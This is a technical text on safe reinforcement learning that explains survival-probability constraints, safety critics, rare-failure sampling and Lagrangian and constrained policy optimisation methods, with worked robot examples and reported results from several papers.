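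### When to prefer them to a survival constraint

Exponential utility suits repeated violations that each do some harm, but less than the first. It also helps when a policy is still so unsafe that clean episodes are rare. In the earlier example with 500 independent steps, where survival probability is 0.0066, $U_{0.1}$ is about 0.62 and its gradient is roughly nine times as large. A designer could begin with a small $\beta$ and raise it as the policy improves. The final $\beta$ should be fairly large if the designer has promised a particular survival rate, because the earlier bound implies

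$$S\ge\frac{U_\beta-e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

A utility of 0.98 guarantees survival of about 97 per cent at $\beta=1$, but only 79 per cent at $\beta=0.1$.

CVaR is the better choice when harm varies widely in size and the worst cases matter most, as with radiation doses. If the average dose over the worst 5 per cent of shifts is at most $d$, then no more than 5 per cent of shifts can exceed $d$. The limit also restricts how far those shifts can exceed $d$, which a survival constraint does not.

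For rare accidents, though, $\alpha$ has to be very small. If 1 per cent of deliveries involve any injury and $\alpha=0.05$, the worst 5 per cent includes every injury along with many harmless deliveries, so CVaR is the expected harm multiplied by 20. To concentrate on the most serious injuries, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01, and then fewer than one delivery in a hundred contributes to the standard gradient.

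## Estimating the survival gradient from sampled episodes

Training on survival yields too few informative episodes at the start and again near the end. Early on, almost every episode contains a violation, so the plain estimate (the survival indicator $Z$ times the summed scores) is almost always zero. In the earlier example with 500 independent steps, the survival probability was 0.0066. A batch of 100 such episodes contains none without a violation about half the time, and the policy then gets no safety update. Other learning rules can have worse effects than making no update. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a method for reaching goals that reinforces the agent's own past trajectories, including those that end in a fall or a collision. This can trap the agent in failure-prone behaviour.

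Late in training, sampled episodes contain few failures. In $n$ episodes with failure probability $p$, the number of failures averages $np$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. With $p=0.001$ and 10,000 episodes, that means 10 failures, give or take 3.2, so the estimated failure probability has a relative standard error of about 32 per cent. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 100,000 episodes, and a policy with a tenth of that failure probability needs ten times as many for the same error. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "curse of rarity".

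### Baselines at both ends of training

Suppose a delivery robot has a single driveway to cross. It crosses at once with probability $q=0.5$, and 0.2 per cent of these crossings end in a collision. Otherwise it waits, which is safe. The failure probability is therefore 0.001, and the derivative of the survival probability with respect to $q$ is $-0.002$. The score is 2 for crossing at once and $-2$ for waiting. The plain estimator gives either 2 or $-2$ in 999 episodes out of 1,000, in nearly equal numbers. Its average over 10,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.02, ten times the size of the derivative.

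Subtracting the survival probability, 0.999, as a baseline changes the weight on the score to 0.001 in a clean episode and $-0.999$ in a failed one. The standard error falls to 0.00063, which is 32 per cent of the derivative. Nearly all the information comes from the ten or so failures, in each of which the robot crossed at once. The baseline removes the noise from the clean episodes but doesn't increase the number of failures. It helps even less at the start of training. If only one episode in 1,000 is clean, the baseline is 0.001, and subtracting it hardly changes the estimate.

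Programmers often use the average of $Z$ over the batch as a baseline. Each episode's baseline then includes its own $Z$, and so depends on its actions. This multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/n$ for a batch of $n$ episodes, a reduction of 10 per cent in a batch of ten. Averaging over only the other episodes removes the bias.

A constant baseline also gives every action in a failed episode the same blame. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which the agent's first action can lead to a branch where a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the agent does last. The last action in that branch deserves no credit, and it gets exactly zero when the expected outcome after it is compared with the expected outcome from the state. A constant baseline gives it credit or blame that cancels only over many episodes. Making that comparison for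 survival requires a safety critic.

### Training a safety critic

The survival probability from a state and action, $Q_t$, satisfies a recursion like the earlier one for $v_t$:

$$Q_t(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb E\big[(1-c_{t+1})\,Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t,a_t\big],\qquad Q_T=1.$$

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) uses an equivalent recursion for patients with sepsis in intensive care. The recursion multiplies the expected survival probability from the next state by $1-h(s,a)$, where $h$ is the hazard of death in the next hour. This factor replaces the usual discount, so existing algorithms need only a small change.

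There are two common ways to fit the critic. Engineers can wait for the episode to end and train the network to predict whether the remaining steps were clean. These labels are unbiased but noisy, because each is only a 0 or a 1. Alternatively, they can train the network toward the right-hand side of the recursion, using its current estimate for $Q_{t+1}$. This technique, called bootstrapping, gives a less noisy target after every step, but errors in later estimates spread to earlier ones.

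An over-optimistic critic weakens the safety gradient and can reverse it. At the second driveway in the earlier example, the true survival probability is 1 after waiting and 0.5 after crossing at once. The robot reaches this driveway without a collision in 60 per cent of episodes, so the derivative is $0.6\times(0.5-1)=-0.30$. If the critic's estimate for crossing at once is 0.9, the derivative shrinks to $-0.06$. If its estimate for waiting is also too low, at 0.85, the derivative becomes $+0.03$, and training makes the robot less careful. An error shared by both actions does not change the expected gradient, because it acts like a baseline. For example, estimates of 0.9 for waiting and 0.4 for crossing at once still give $-0.30$.

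Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train the opposite quantity, the probability of a violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t,a_t\big].$$

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, this is the true failure probability. A smaller value makes the critic underestimate distant dangers. At 0.99, for example, a certain collision 50 steps ahead scores only 0.61. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides on recorded transitions.

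This estimate determines when the recovery policy takes over from the task policy, and the recovery policy is trained to minimise it. A shared error does matter here, because a critic whose estimates are too low everywhere never triggers the switch.

Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, so that the robot doesn't have to learn through uncontrolled accidents. They collected these violations by methods such as steering toward the nearest obstacle. In a task where a simulated arm had to extract a block without toppling others, performance was much worse without this pretraining, but 1,000 recorded transitions were enough. Across six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened,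 so the critic had usually detected the danger, but too late for the recovery policy to avoid it.

### Reachability estimation and conservative critics

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability $p(s)$ of reaching a violation from state $s$. Their training target is

$$\max\{c_t,\;\gamma\,p(s_{t+1})\}.$$

Since $c_t$ is either 0 or 1, this equals $c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,p(s_{t+1})$, which is the Recovery RL target without the action. The discount biases it in the same way.

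However, Ganai and colleagues use the failure probability $p$ under the safest possible policy to blend two objectives. This probability shows where a violation is unavoidable. Training maximises reward under a safety constraint where $p$ is near 0 and minimises total future cost where $p$ is near 1, so an agent that can't avoid a violation is still trained to limit the damage.

For $p$ to approach the safest policy's failure probability, its learning rate has to be lower than the policy's but higher than the multiplier's. When Ganai and colleagues raised the rate, $p$ followed the current policy's failure probability instead. When they lowered it too much, the multiplier could grow very large before $p$ caught up. Both changes made the agent overcautious and reduced its reward. With the intended rates, the method had the best overall balance of reward and violations in their tests. On a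 button-pressing task, one competitor earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations.

Another response to over-optimism is to deliberately bias the critic toward caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, and the agent checks this estimate against a threshold before taking each action. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared this critic with an ordinary one on a simple system with known safety values. The conservative critic understated safety, as intended, but by different amounts in different states. An uneven bias can change which action looks safer, so it can distort the gradient as well as make the agent too cautious.

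In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several critics and average the most pessimistic predictions. This adds the most caution where the critics disagree, which tends to be in unfamiliar situations. The critics also predict only $H$ steps ahead. For a simulated four-legged robot, a horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked best under unexpected pushes. A shorter horizon can miss failures that take several steps to develop, while critics with a 50-step horizon were harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar terrain.

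### Whether a critic lowers the variance

With the SPG-Actor-Critic weights, $Z_tQ_t$, an episode contributes to the gradient only up to its first violation. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of these weights has no more variance than the sum of the plain estimator's weights. But the proof leaves out the scores, and they call lower variance in the gradient estimate itself "merely an intuition".

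An exact critic can't add variance to a single action's term, because it averages over the future. But the terms of different actions can cancel in the plain estimator, and a critic can prevent this. Suppose a robot on a narrow path steers left or right twice, and stays on the path only if it steers once each way. One parameter sets the probability of steering left at both steps, currently 0.5, with scores of 0.5 for left and $-0.5$ for right. The plain estimate is zero if the robot leaves the path, and also zero if it stays on, because the two scores cancel. The correct gradient is zero too. An exact critic gives the first action a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1 or 0, so each episode yields either 0.25 or $-0.25$. This adds variance, though the average is still zero.

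Such exact cancellation is unlikely in a realistic task. Chen and colleagues compared the two estimators on their five-obstacle field, using 20-step episodes and a survival target of 95 per cent. They trained policies with each estimator in five runs of 250,000 episodes. Both estimators approached the target with similar returns, but survival converged faster and varied less between runs when the critic was used.

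The critic in this test had only two learned parameters, and its output rose from 0 to 1 with distance from the nearest obstacle. That distance must be measured after the action has moved the agent. Otherwise every action in a state gets the same weight, and the safety gradient averages to zero. The multiplier settled near 20 with the plain estimator and near 10 with the critic. It should be the same for two unbiased estimators that lead to the same policy, so the critic probably introduced some bias, unless the runs found different policies.

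### A sliding window between cost and survival

The product in the survival objective can also cover fewer steps. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, slide a window of $N+1$ steps along the episode and count the windows without a violation:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\;\prod_{u=t-N}^{t}(1-c_u)\Big]\;\ge\;T+1-N-\delta.$$

At $N=0$, each window is a single step, and the condition limits the expected number of violations to $\delta$. At $N=T$, one window covers the whole episode, and the condition is the survival constraint.

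The threshold guarantees a survival probability of at least $1-\delta$ for every $N$. There are $T+1-N$ windows, so the condition limits the expected number of windows with a violation to at most $\delta$. The windows together cover every step, so by Boole's inequality the probability of a violation at any step is also at most $\delta$.

But intermediate windows can be stricter than either limit. With $N=5$, an isolated violation in the middle of an episode falls in six windows. If $\delta=0.05$ and all violations are like this, only 0.8 per cent of episodes are allowed to fail, compared with 5 per cent at $N=0$ or $N=T$.

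Chen and Paternain don't enforce this threshold during training. At each step, their algorithm adds a bonus of $\lambda$ to the reward if the whole window up to that step is safe, and it adjusts $\lambda$ according to whether complete episodes are free of violations. A violation therefore removes the bonus only while it remains in the window. With $N=5$, the bonus is lost at the violating step and the next five.

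Even during that gap, the agent has a reason to be careful, because another violation prolongs it. A first violation loses the agent six bonuses, and a second one three steps later loses it three more. A robot that has hit someone therefore still benefits from avoiding other people. The bonus also comes soon after the actions that earn it, which makes the gradient less noisy. However, training no longer maximises survival itself.

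Chen and Paternain tested $N=5$ with a simulated ball and a simulated car on three tasks each. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the survival target was 0.95. Each table cell gives the return, then the share of clean episodes.

| Task | Expected cost ($N=0$) | Window ($N=5$) | Whole episode ($N=T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 373.84; 0.60 | 379.93; 0.87 | 3.14; 0.61 |
| BallCircle | 103.30; 0.63 | 142.89; 0.84 | 18.05; 0.81 |
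| BallReach | 0.93; 0.66 | 1.48; 0.80 | −0.66; 0.76 |
| CarRun | 240.69; 0.56 | 230.29; 0.88 | 71.16; 0.87 |
| CarCircle | 54.94; 0.75 | 63.69; 0.82 | 26.88; 0.96 |
| CarReach | 1.18; 0.89 | 1.69; 0.88 | 0.01; 0.97 |

The window gave much higher returns than whole-episode survival on every task, and slightly or clearly better survival on four. It never reached the target of 0.95, which the whole-episode method met on two tasks, but with much lower reward. According to the paper's table, the window earned less reward than the expected-cost method on CarRun and was marginally less safe on CarReach. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that the window had higher reward and was safer on all six tasks.

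### Sampling rare failures on purpose

None of these methods produces more failures to learn from once the policy is fairly safe. In a simulator, engineers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common and corrects for the change, as Greenberg and colleagues did for CVaR. Let $P(x)$ be the real probability of a scenario $x$, $q(x)$ its probability in training, and $g(x)$ the gradient estimate from an episode in that scenario. Then

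$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x)\Big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[g(x)\big],$$

provided that $q(x)$ is positive wherever $P(x)$ is. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) uses the same kind of weight to estimate real-world performance from simulated runs.

Suppose a child runs in front of the robot in 1 per cent of deliveries, the robot hits the child in a tenth of those, and all other deliveries are safe. The failure probability is 0.001. If the simulator puts a child in half of 10,000 training episodes, about 500 of them end in a collision, each with a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. The relative standard error of the estimated failure probability drops from 32 to 4.4 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 episodes to reach the same error.

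The method depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Episodes without a child have a weight of 1.98, so if the robot unexpectedly hits someone in one of them, that collision counts as much as 99 collisions with a child. Weights also multiply if the simulator changes the odds at every step, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of almost 14,000.

The gradient estimate is least noisy when each scenario $x$ is sampled with probability proportional to $P(x)$ times the size of its gradient. He and colleagues derive this rule but can't compute the gradient sizes in advance, so they train a network to predict failure and sample riskier scenarios more often. Predicted risk is an imperfect substitute for gradient size, because the policy learns nothing from an unavoidable failure but may learn a lot from a near miss. They mix in some uniform sampling so that no scenario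 has zero probability. They then resample the collected data according to the weights, which only approximately removes the bias because scenarios missing from the data can't be resampled.

In simulated manipulation tasks, the failure rate after 12 rounds of training was 2.34 per cent with guided sampling and 3.36 per cent with random sampling. For a simulated four-legged robot, the failure rate fell from 0.000358 to 0.000243 over six rounds. Adjusting the rule that switches between the new policy and the original one lowered it to 0.000147, so the sampling accounts for only about half of the total improvement. On a real robot arm, the weights were so uneven that 50 test runs were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones.

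*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models. The method draws outputs from a distribution in which failures are more likely, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model fails.

### Failures that drop out of the data

As the policy improves, recent episodes contain fewer failures. A critic trained only on those episodes can drift toward predicting safety everywhere, and the safety gradient then fades even though the policy still needs it to avoid failures. The policy may return to risky actions until new failures correct the critic. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a related data gap for a robot that handles a bag. If the stored data come from a safety policy that never grasps the bag, the critic can't reliably evaluate the actions of a task policy that does.

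Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of each training batch from each store, so old failures stay in the training data even as new ones become rare. Nanayakkara's data had a similar imbalance from the start, with deaths making up only 0.07 per cent of the recorded patient states. When training the hazard model, Nanayakkara therefore oversampled patients who had died.

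Rebalancing distorts the probabilities unless the designer corrects for it. If one example in 1,000 is unsafe but half of each batch is, the odds of failure in the training data are 999 times too high. A state with a true failure probability of 1 per cent then gets an estimate of about 91 per cent. Dividing the predicted odds by 999 corrects this. The bias from old failures is harder to remove, because they came from earlier, less capable policies. A robot that used to fall after every stumble may since have learned to recover, but the stored examples still label the stumble as unsafe.

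Extra training on failures can also make a policy worse in ordinary situations. In a set of two-armed manipulation tasks, the specialist policy that He and colleagues trained on risky scenarios failed 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent for the original policy. They therefore kept the original policy unchanged and used the specialist only when the predicted risk was high, which reduced the failure rate to 13.3 per cent.

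When the environment changes, remembering earlier tasks can conflict with staying safe. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that standard safe methods had lower safety costs but forgot more of the earlier tasks. Replaying old experience reduced forgetting but raised safety costs. A safety-aware version of elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks, had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting in one set of tests, but it earned less reward.

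## Setting the weight on safety during training

The simplest way to combine the estimated reward and safety gradients into one update is to add $\lambda\nabla S$ to $\nabla J$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. On the squatting task of Mestres and colleagues, ordinary PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as their constrained algorithm when the weight was well chosen. But the right weight varied a lot between tasks, and they know of no way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties for a drone that had to avoid obstacles, PPO training became unstable.

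The alternatives are to adjust the multiplier during training, or to limit each update so that it keeps the policy safe.

### The primal-dual algorithm

Primal-dual methods update two things in turn: the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). Chen and colleagues give a version for a survival constraint. It starts with a multiplier of zero and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode, and record the rewards, the scores and whether the episode was clean.
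2. Estimate $\nabla J$ with the usual reward-to-go formula and $\nabla S$ with SPG-REINFORCE or SPG-Actor-Critic.
3. Update the policy: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\big(\widehat{\nabla J}+\lambda\widehat{\nabla S}\big)$.
4. Take $Z$ from an episode of the updated policy, and update the multiplier: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda-\eta_\lambda[Z-(1-\delta)]\big)$.

The step sizes $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ set how fast each variable moves. With a survival target of 95 per cent, a clean episode ($Z=1$) lowers the multiplier by $0.05\,\eta_\lambda$, and a failed episode ($Z=0$) raises it by $0.95\,\eta_\lambda$. Cancelling one failure therefore takes 19 clean episodes, and the multiplier stays level on average when 5 per cent of episodes fail.

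Chen and colleagues used $\eta_\lambda=0.002$ on their five-obstacle field. At that rate, the multiplier takes about 22,000 episodes to rise from 0 to 20 if the policy fails half the time, and 200,000 if it fails 10 per cent of the time. Falling from 20 back to 0 also takes 200,000 episodes, even if the policy never fails again.

As long as the multiplier never reaches zero, $\lambda/\eta_\lambda$ is the number of failures so far in excess of 5 per cent. A multiplier of 20 corresponds to 10,000 excess failures, which makes 22,500 failures over the 250,000 training episodes, or 9 per cent. A smaller dual step would make training smoother, but the agent would have to fail more often before the multiplier reached the same level. Failures in a simulator waste only computing time, but on a real pavement they would mean thousands of collisions.

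### The duality gap

For a given $\lambda$, let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian any policy can reach. This value is at least the best return under the constraint, because a policy that meets the constraint has a safety term of at least zero. The lowest $d(\lambda)$ over all multipliers is the dual optimum, and the duality gap is its distance from the best constrained return. If the gap is zero, $d(\lambda)$ equals the best constrained return at the multiplier that minimizes it.

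For expected cost, the gap is zero provided that the policy class can represent any policy, a known result that Chen and colleagues rely on. The reason is that expected return and expected cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and that the achievable frequencies form a convex set. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use these facts in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A single policy can therefore match any average of two policies' results, and the constrained problem becomes a linear program.

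Survival probability isn't linear in these frequencies, since it depends on whether violations fall in the same episode. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is still at most $\lambda T\delta$, the same bound, with the same $\lambda$, as for the return lost under the strict violation budget. In the earlier 100-step example, this bound is 9.9 points. If the policy's input includes the failure flag and the time step, survival becomes an ordinary expected return, so the argument for expected cost applies again and there is no gap.

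### Safe on average over training

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the survival probability averaged over the policies produced during training is at least $1-\delta$. The average return falls short of the constrained optimum by at most $\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2/2$ plus the error in the policy updates. With their step size, the first term is 0.0009 points.

The proofs assume that step 3 trains the policy until it is nearly optimal for the current multiplier. The experiments used a single gradient step instead.

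Even the ideal algorithm guarantees the failure rate only as an average over the policies it produces. The earlier agent's best policy always fails below a multiplier of 10 and never fails above it, and failure is allowed 10 per cent of the time. The ideal algorithm raises the multiplier to 10 and then keeps it close to that value. A policy that always fails raises the multiplier by $0.9\,\eta_\lambda$, and the next nine policies, which never fail, lower it by $0.1\,\eta_\lambda$ each. The average failure rate is 10 per cent, but one policy in ten fails every time, and an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment will deploy it.

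Drawing a saved policy at random for each episode would achieve the average, much like the weighted coin of Schmid and colleagues, but it would mean knowingly sending out some robots with a bad policy. It is better to test several saved policies and keep one that meets the target on its own. Some newer methods aim to make the last policy good, not just the average. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, C-PG, which penalises large multipliers and whose last policy provably converges under conditions on the shape of the objective.

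### What goes wrong in practice

The multiplier lags behind the changing policy because its updates depend on past failures. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this lag as the root cause of the instability. Four problems are common, and an engineer can tell them apart by plotting the failure rate, the return and the multiplier together. The table assumes a survival target of 95 per cent.

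| Problem | Failure rate | Return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Swings above and below 5% | Rises and falls with the failure rate | Peaks each time the failure rate falls through 5% |
| Overshoot | Drops far below 5%, then creeps back | Dips, then recovers | Peaks once, then declines slowly |
| Inactivity | Stays at zero | Stays at the level of doing nothing | Falls in a straight line |
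| Settling short | Levels off below 5% | Levels off below what the limit would allow | Falls to zero and stays there |

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC* that the policy oscillates because the multiplier falls once the policy is safe enough, so the reward term dominates and the policy moves back across the limit. Small fluctuations may be sampling noise, since the failure rate over 100 episodes varies by about two percentage points even if the policy does not change.

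Overshoot happens because the multiplier keeps rising as long as the failure rate is above the target, even when that rate is already dropping fast. A survival constraint makes this worse because the multiplier can rise 19 times as fast as it can fall.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. If the overshoot is large enough, the agent may stop doing the task altogether, like the robot that stays in the depot. The robot may stay there long after the multiplier has fallen, because a robot that almost never leaves collects almost no data on making deliveries.

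When the multiplier is zero and the failure rate is below 5 per cent, the policy that earns the most reward may happen to be safe enough. But the policy may also be stuck, in which case the multiplier can no longer influence it because it can't go below zero.

Results varied widely in Liu and colleagues' own experiments. They trained on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with an average-cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. On HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic with an ordinary multiplier had an average cost of 195.3 ± 389.3. Those numbers would result from four runs with costs near zero and one run that broke the speed limit at nearly all of its 1,000 steps. The method also had the highest average reward on that task, probably because of that same run.

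### Controllers for the multiplier

Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020 that borrows from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. With $e_k$ as the failure rate in batch $k$ minus the allowed rate, a full PID controller sets

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big).$$

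The proportional term $K_Pe_k$ responds to the current error and is zero when the policy reaches the target. The derivative term responds to the trend in the error, so it lowers the weight on safety when failures are already falling. Both should reduce overshoot, though a derivative computed from a few failures is mostly noise.

The method described in *CSPO* (2026) also divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. This keeps the direction of the update the same but prevents a large multiplier from causing huge steps. At $\lambda=20$, the reward gradient has a weight of about 0.05 and the safety gradient 0.95.

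The evidence for PID control is mixed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* reports that it often does no better than the ordinary update and adds settings to tune. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two actor-critic algorithms had average costs above the limit in seven of 16 cases with ordinary multipliers and in five of 16 with PID control. PID control fixed the problem on HalfCheetah, where the cost fell from 195.3 to 3.0, but it doubled the cost on Hopper, from 17.1 to 34.1. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (January 2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates the disturbances affecting the agent's cost and compensates for them. Its formula includes the PID and ordinary updates as special cases.

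Liu and colleagues' own method adds a second multiplier that never falls. When the cost critic predicts that an action's cost will be too high, the algorithm searches for a lower-cost action nearby and trains the policy toward it. The second multiplier sets the strength of this correction. Because it keeps its value after the policy becomes safe, the correction returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. All 16 average costs were below the limit of 25, and the highest was 15.6. Some were so low that the policy had probably settled for less reward than the limit allowed. On Hopper, one version had an average cost of 0.7 and the lowest reward of the seven methods compared.

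### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2017 with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Instead of carrying a multiplier from one update to the next, CPO solves a small constrained problem at every update. In the notation of Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021), in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, slightly simplified, the change $x$ in the parameters solves

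$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad C+g_c^\top x\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top Hx\le\kappa,$$

where $g$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the return and the cost. The first condition requires the predicted cost after the update to be within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, with $H$ measuring how much a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. If no $x$ meets both conditions, CPO ignores the reward and takes the largest permitted step that reduces the cost. It then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy both limits.

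CPO aims to keep every policy safe during training, not just the average one, but its cost predictions are only approximate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it ended with an average cost above the limit on six of eight tasks. It was still improving on several of them because it needs more data than the methods it was compared with.

Van Havermaet and colleagues adapted CPO to survival. In their setting, the first violation ends the episode and has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. They noticed that the reward for failing still affects which of the policies that meet the cost limit scores highest on CPO's objective. In a small grid, three routes fail about 88, 10 and 0 per cent of the time, and all three meet the limit. The first scores highest if the reward for failing is 0, the second if it is −10 and the third if it is −100.

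Masked constrained policy optimization removes the failure reward from the training signal. It also fits its reward predictions only to steps before a failure, so a failure doesn't lower the predicted value of a route. Safety then depends on the constraint alone. In a navigation task with unsafe lakes, standard constrained policy optimization (CPO) avoided all risk once the failure reward was −5,000, while the masked version performed as it had at −500. On a second map, where failing earned 0 and every other step earned a negative reward, CPO learned to fail as often as possible.

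These tests required the agent to survive only 10 or 20 per cent of episodes. Van Havermaet and colleagues chose such loose limits because the two methods differ most there. They also compared route lengths with the hazards switched off, which favours an agent that walks straight through a lake. An engineer with a target of 95 per cent survival can learn little from either comparison.

### Boundary-seeking policy gradient

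Fan and colleagues published their method in August 2026 to deal with policies that settle below the cost limit. They prove that if every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit, then every best constrained policy reaches it exactly. If a constrained policy stayed below the limit, mixing in a little of a reward-maximising policy would raise the return without breaking the limit, so the original policy couldn't have been the best.

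Their update has two parts. The first is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed, so it raises the return while leaving the cost unchanged to first order. The second is a step along the cost gradient, proportional to the gap between the policy's cost and the limit, that lowers the cost when it is above the limit and raises it when it is below.

For example, let the reward gradient be $(3,4)$ and the cost gradient $(1,0)$, with the policy 5 units under the limit and a strength of 0.1 for the second part. The first part is $(0,4)$ and the second is $(0.5,0)$, for a total of $(0.5,4)$. An ordinary Lagrangian step with a multiplier of 2.5 would be the same, but here the multiplier is computed directly from these values instead of being trained.

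With exact gradients and shrinking steps, the cost converges to the limit from either side. In a test on one Safety-Gymnasium task, PointGoal, the method earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost near the limit, while their costs stayed well below it. Fan and colleagues show these results only as curves and didn't test a multiplier method for comparison.

The method treats the limit as a target, which is a drawback when the harm is serious. If the most rewarding policy already survives 99 per cent of the time and the limit is 95 per cent, the second part of the update makes the agent less safe without increasing its reward. Even when taking as much risk as the limit allows does increase reward, a policy that hovers around the limit will violate it about half the time, so an engineer would have to aim for a stricter limit than the real one.

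### Humanoid and drone training

In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended an algorithm from 2025, robust safe gradient flow, to more kinds of constraint, including survival, and to the biased gradient estimates that PPO produces. Like CPO, the algorithm limits each update, but its condition depends on how much room is left. For a survival constraint, the update direction $\xi$ is the vector closest to $\nabla J$ that satisfies

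$$\nabla S^\top\xi\;\ge\;\alpha\,(1-\delta-S)+\frac\beta2\|\xi\|^2.$$

If survival is below the target, the update must raise it at a rate proportional to the shortfall; if it is above, the update may lower it by only a fraction of the slack. The last term is a margin for error in the linear prediction. Suppose $\alpha$ times the step size is 0.1 and the target is 95 per cent. At 97 per cent survival, one update may reduce survival by at most 0.2 percentage points. At 85 per cent, it must raise survival by at least one percentage point.

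With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe at every update. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with estimates instead of exact gradients, any safety violation stays below a bound with high probability. The bound consists of the bias in the estimates and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

An engineer can add the method to existing software as a filter. The program runs a normal PPO update and keeps it if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the program takes the nearest step that does.

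They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly to targets among obstacles, some of which moved toward it. The squatting robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and the crawling robot had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. The drone had to stay 0.1 metres clear of obstacles and of the edge of the arena. The survival constraint stalled learning, so they limited a cumulative cost instead. In ten-second humanoid episodes with an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, one unsafe step added as much cost as about 5,000 safe steps, or ten episodes, could offset. Safe steps near the edge of the safe set offset less, so training encouraged the robot to stay away from the edge.

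The walking policy had far fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. On the drone task, violations stayed low throughout training, while PPO had more violations but earned a higher return. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles, though these demonstrations didn't measure a failure rate.

The guarantee explains little of this success. In the squatting task, $\alpha$ times the step size was 0.00001, and training took about 6,000 updates. Even if every assumption held, the theory would guarantee removing only about 6 per cent of an initial violation over the whole run. Estimating survival to within one percentage point at every update, with 95 per cent confidence over the run, would also take about 260,000 complete episodes per update, whereas the experiment used 4,096 half-second segments. Mestres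 and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet the conditions on sample and step sizes, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

### Putting the survival gradient into each method

The survival gradient $\nabla S$ can be used unchanged with a fixed weight, the primal-dual algorithm or the PID controllers. The last two need only one more quantity, the share of failed episodes, to adjust the multiplier.

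CPO and its masked version can also use the survival gradient. The easiest way is to assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and end the episode there, as Van Havermaet and colleagues did. If the cost isn't discounted, the existing cost gradient is then the negative of the survival gradient. But CPO's safety-only step is risky when almost every episode fails. The step is the same size however small the gradient is, so the policy moves the full permitted distance in a direction estimated from very few episodes without a violation.

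The boundary-seeking formula also works with $-\nabla S$ as the cost gradient, but only part of its theory still applies. The proof that the best policy uses the whole budget requires a policy that observes the failure flag. The convergence proof requires the length of the cost gradient to stay above some positive minimum, but the survival gradient is close to zero for a policy that nearly always fails.

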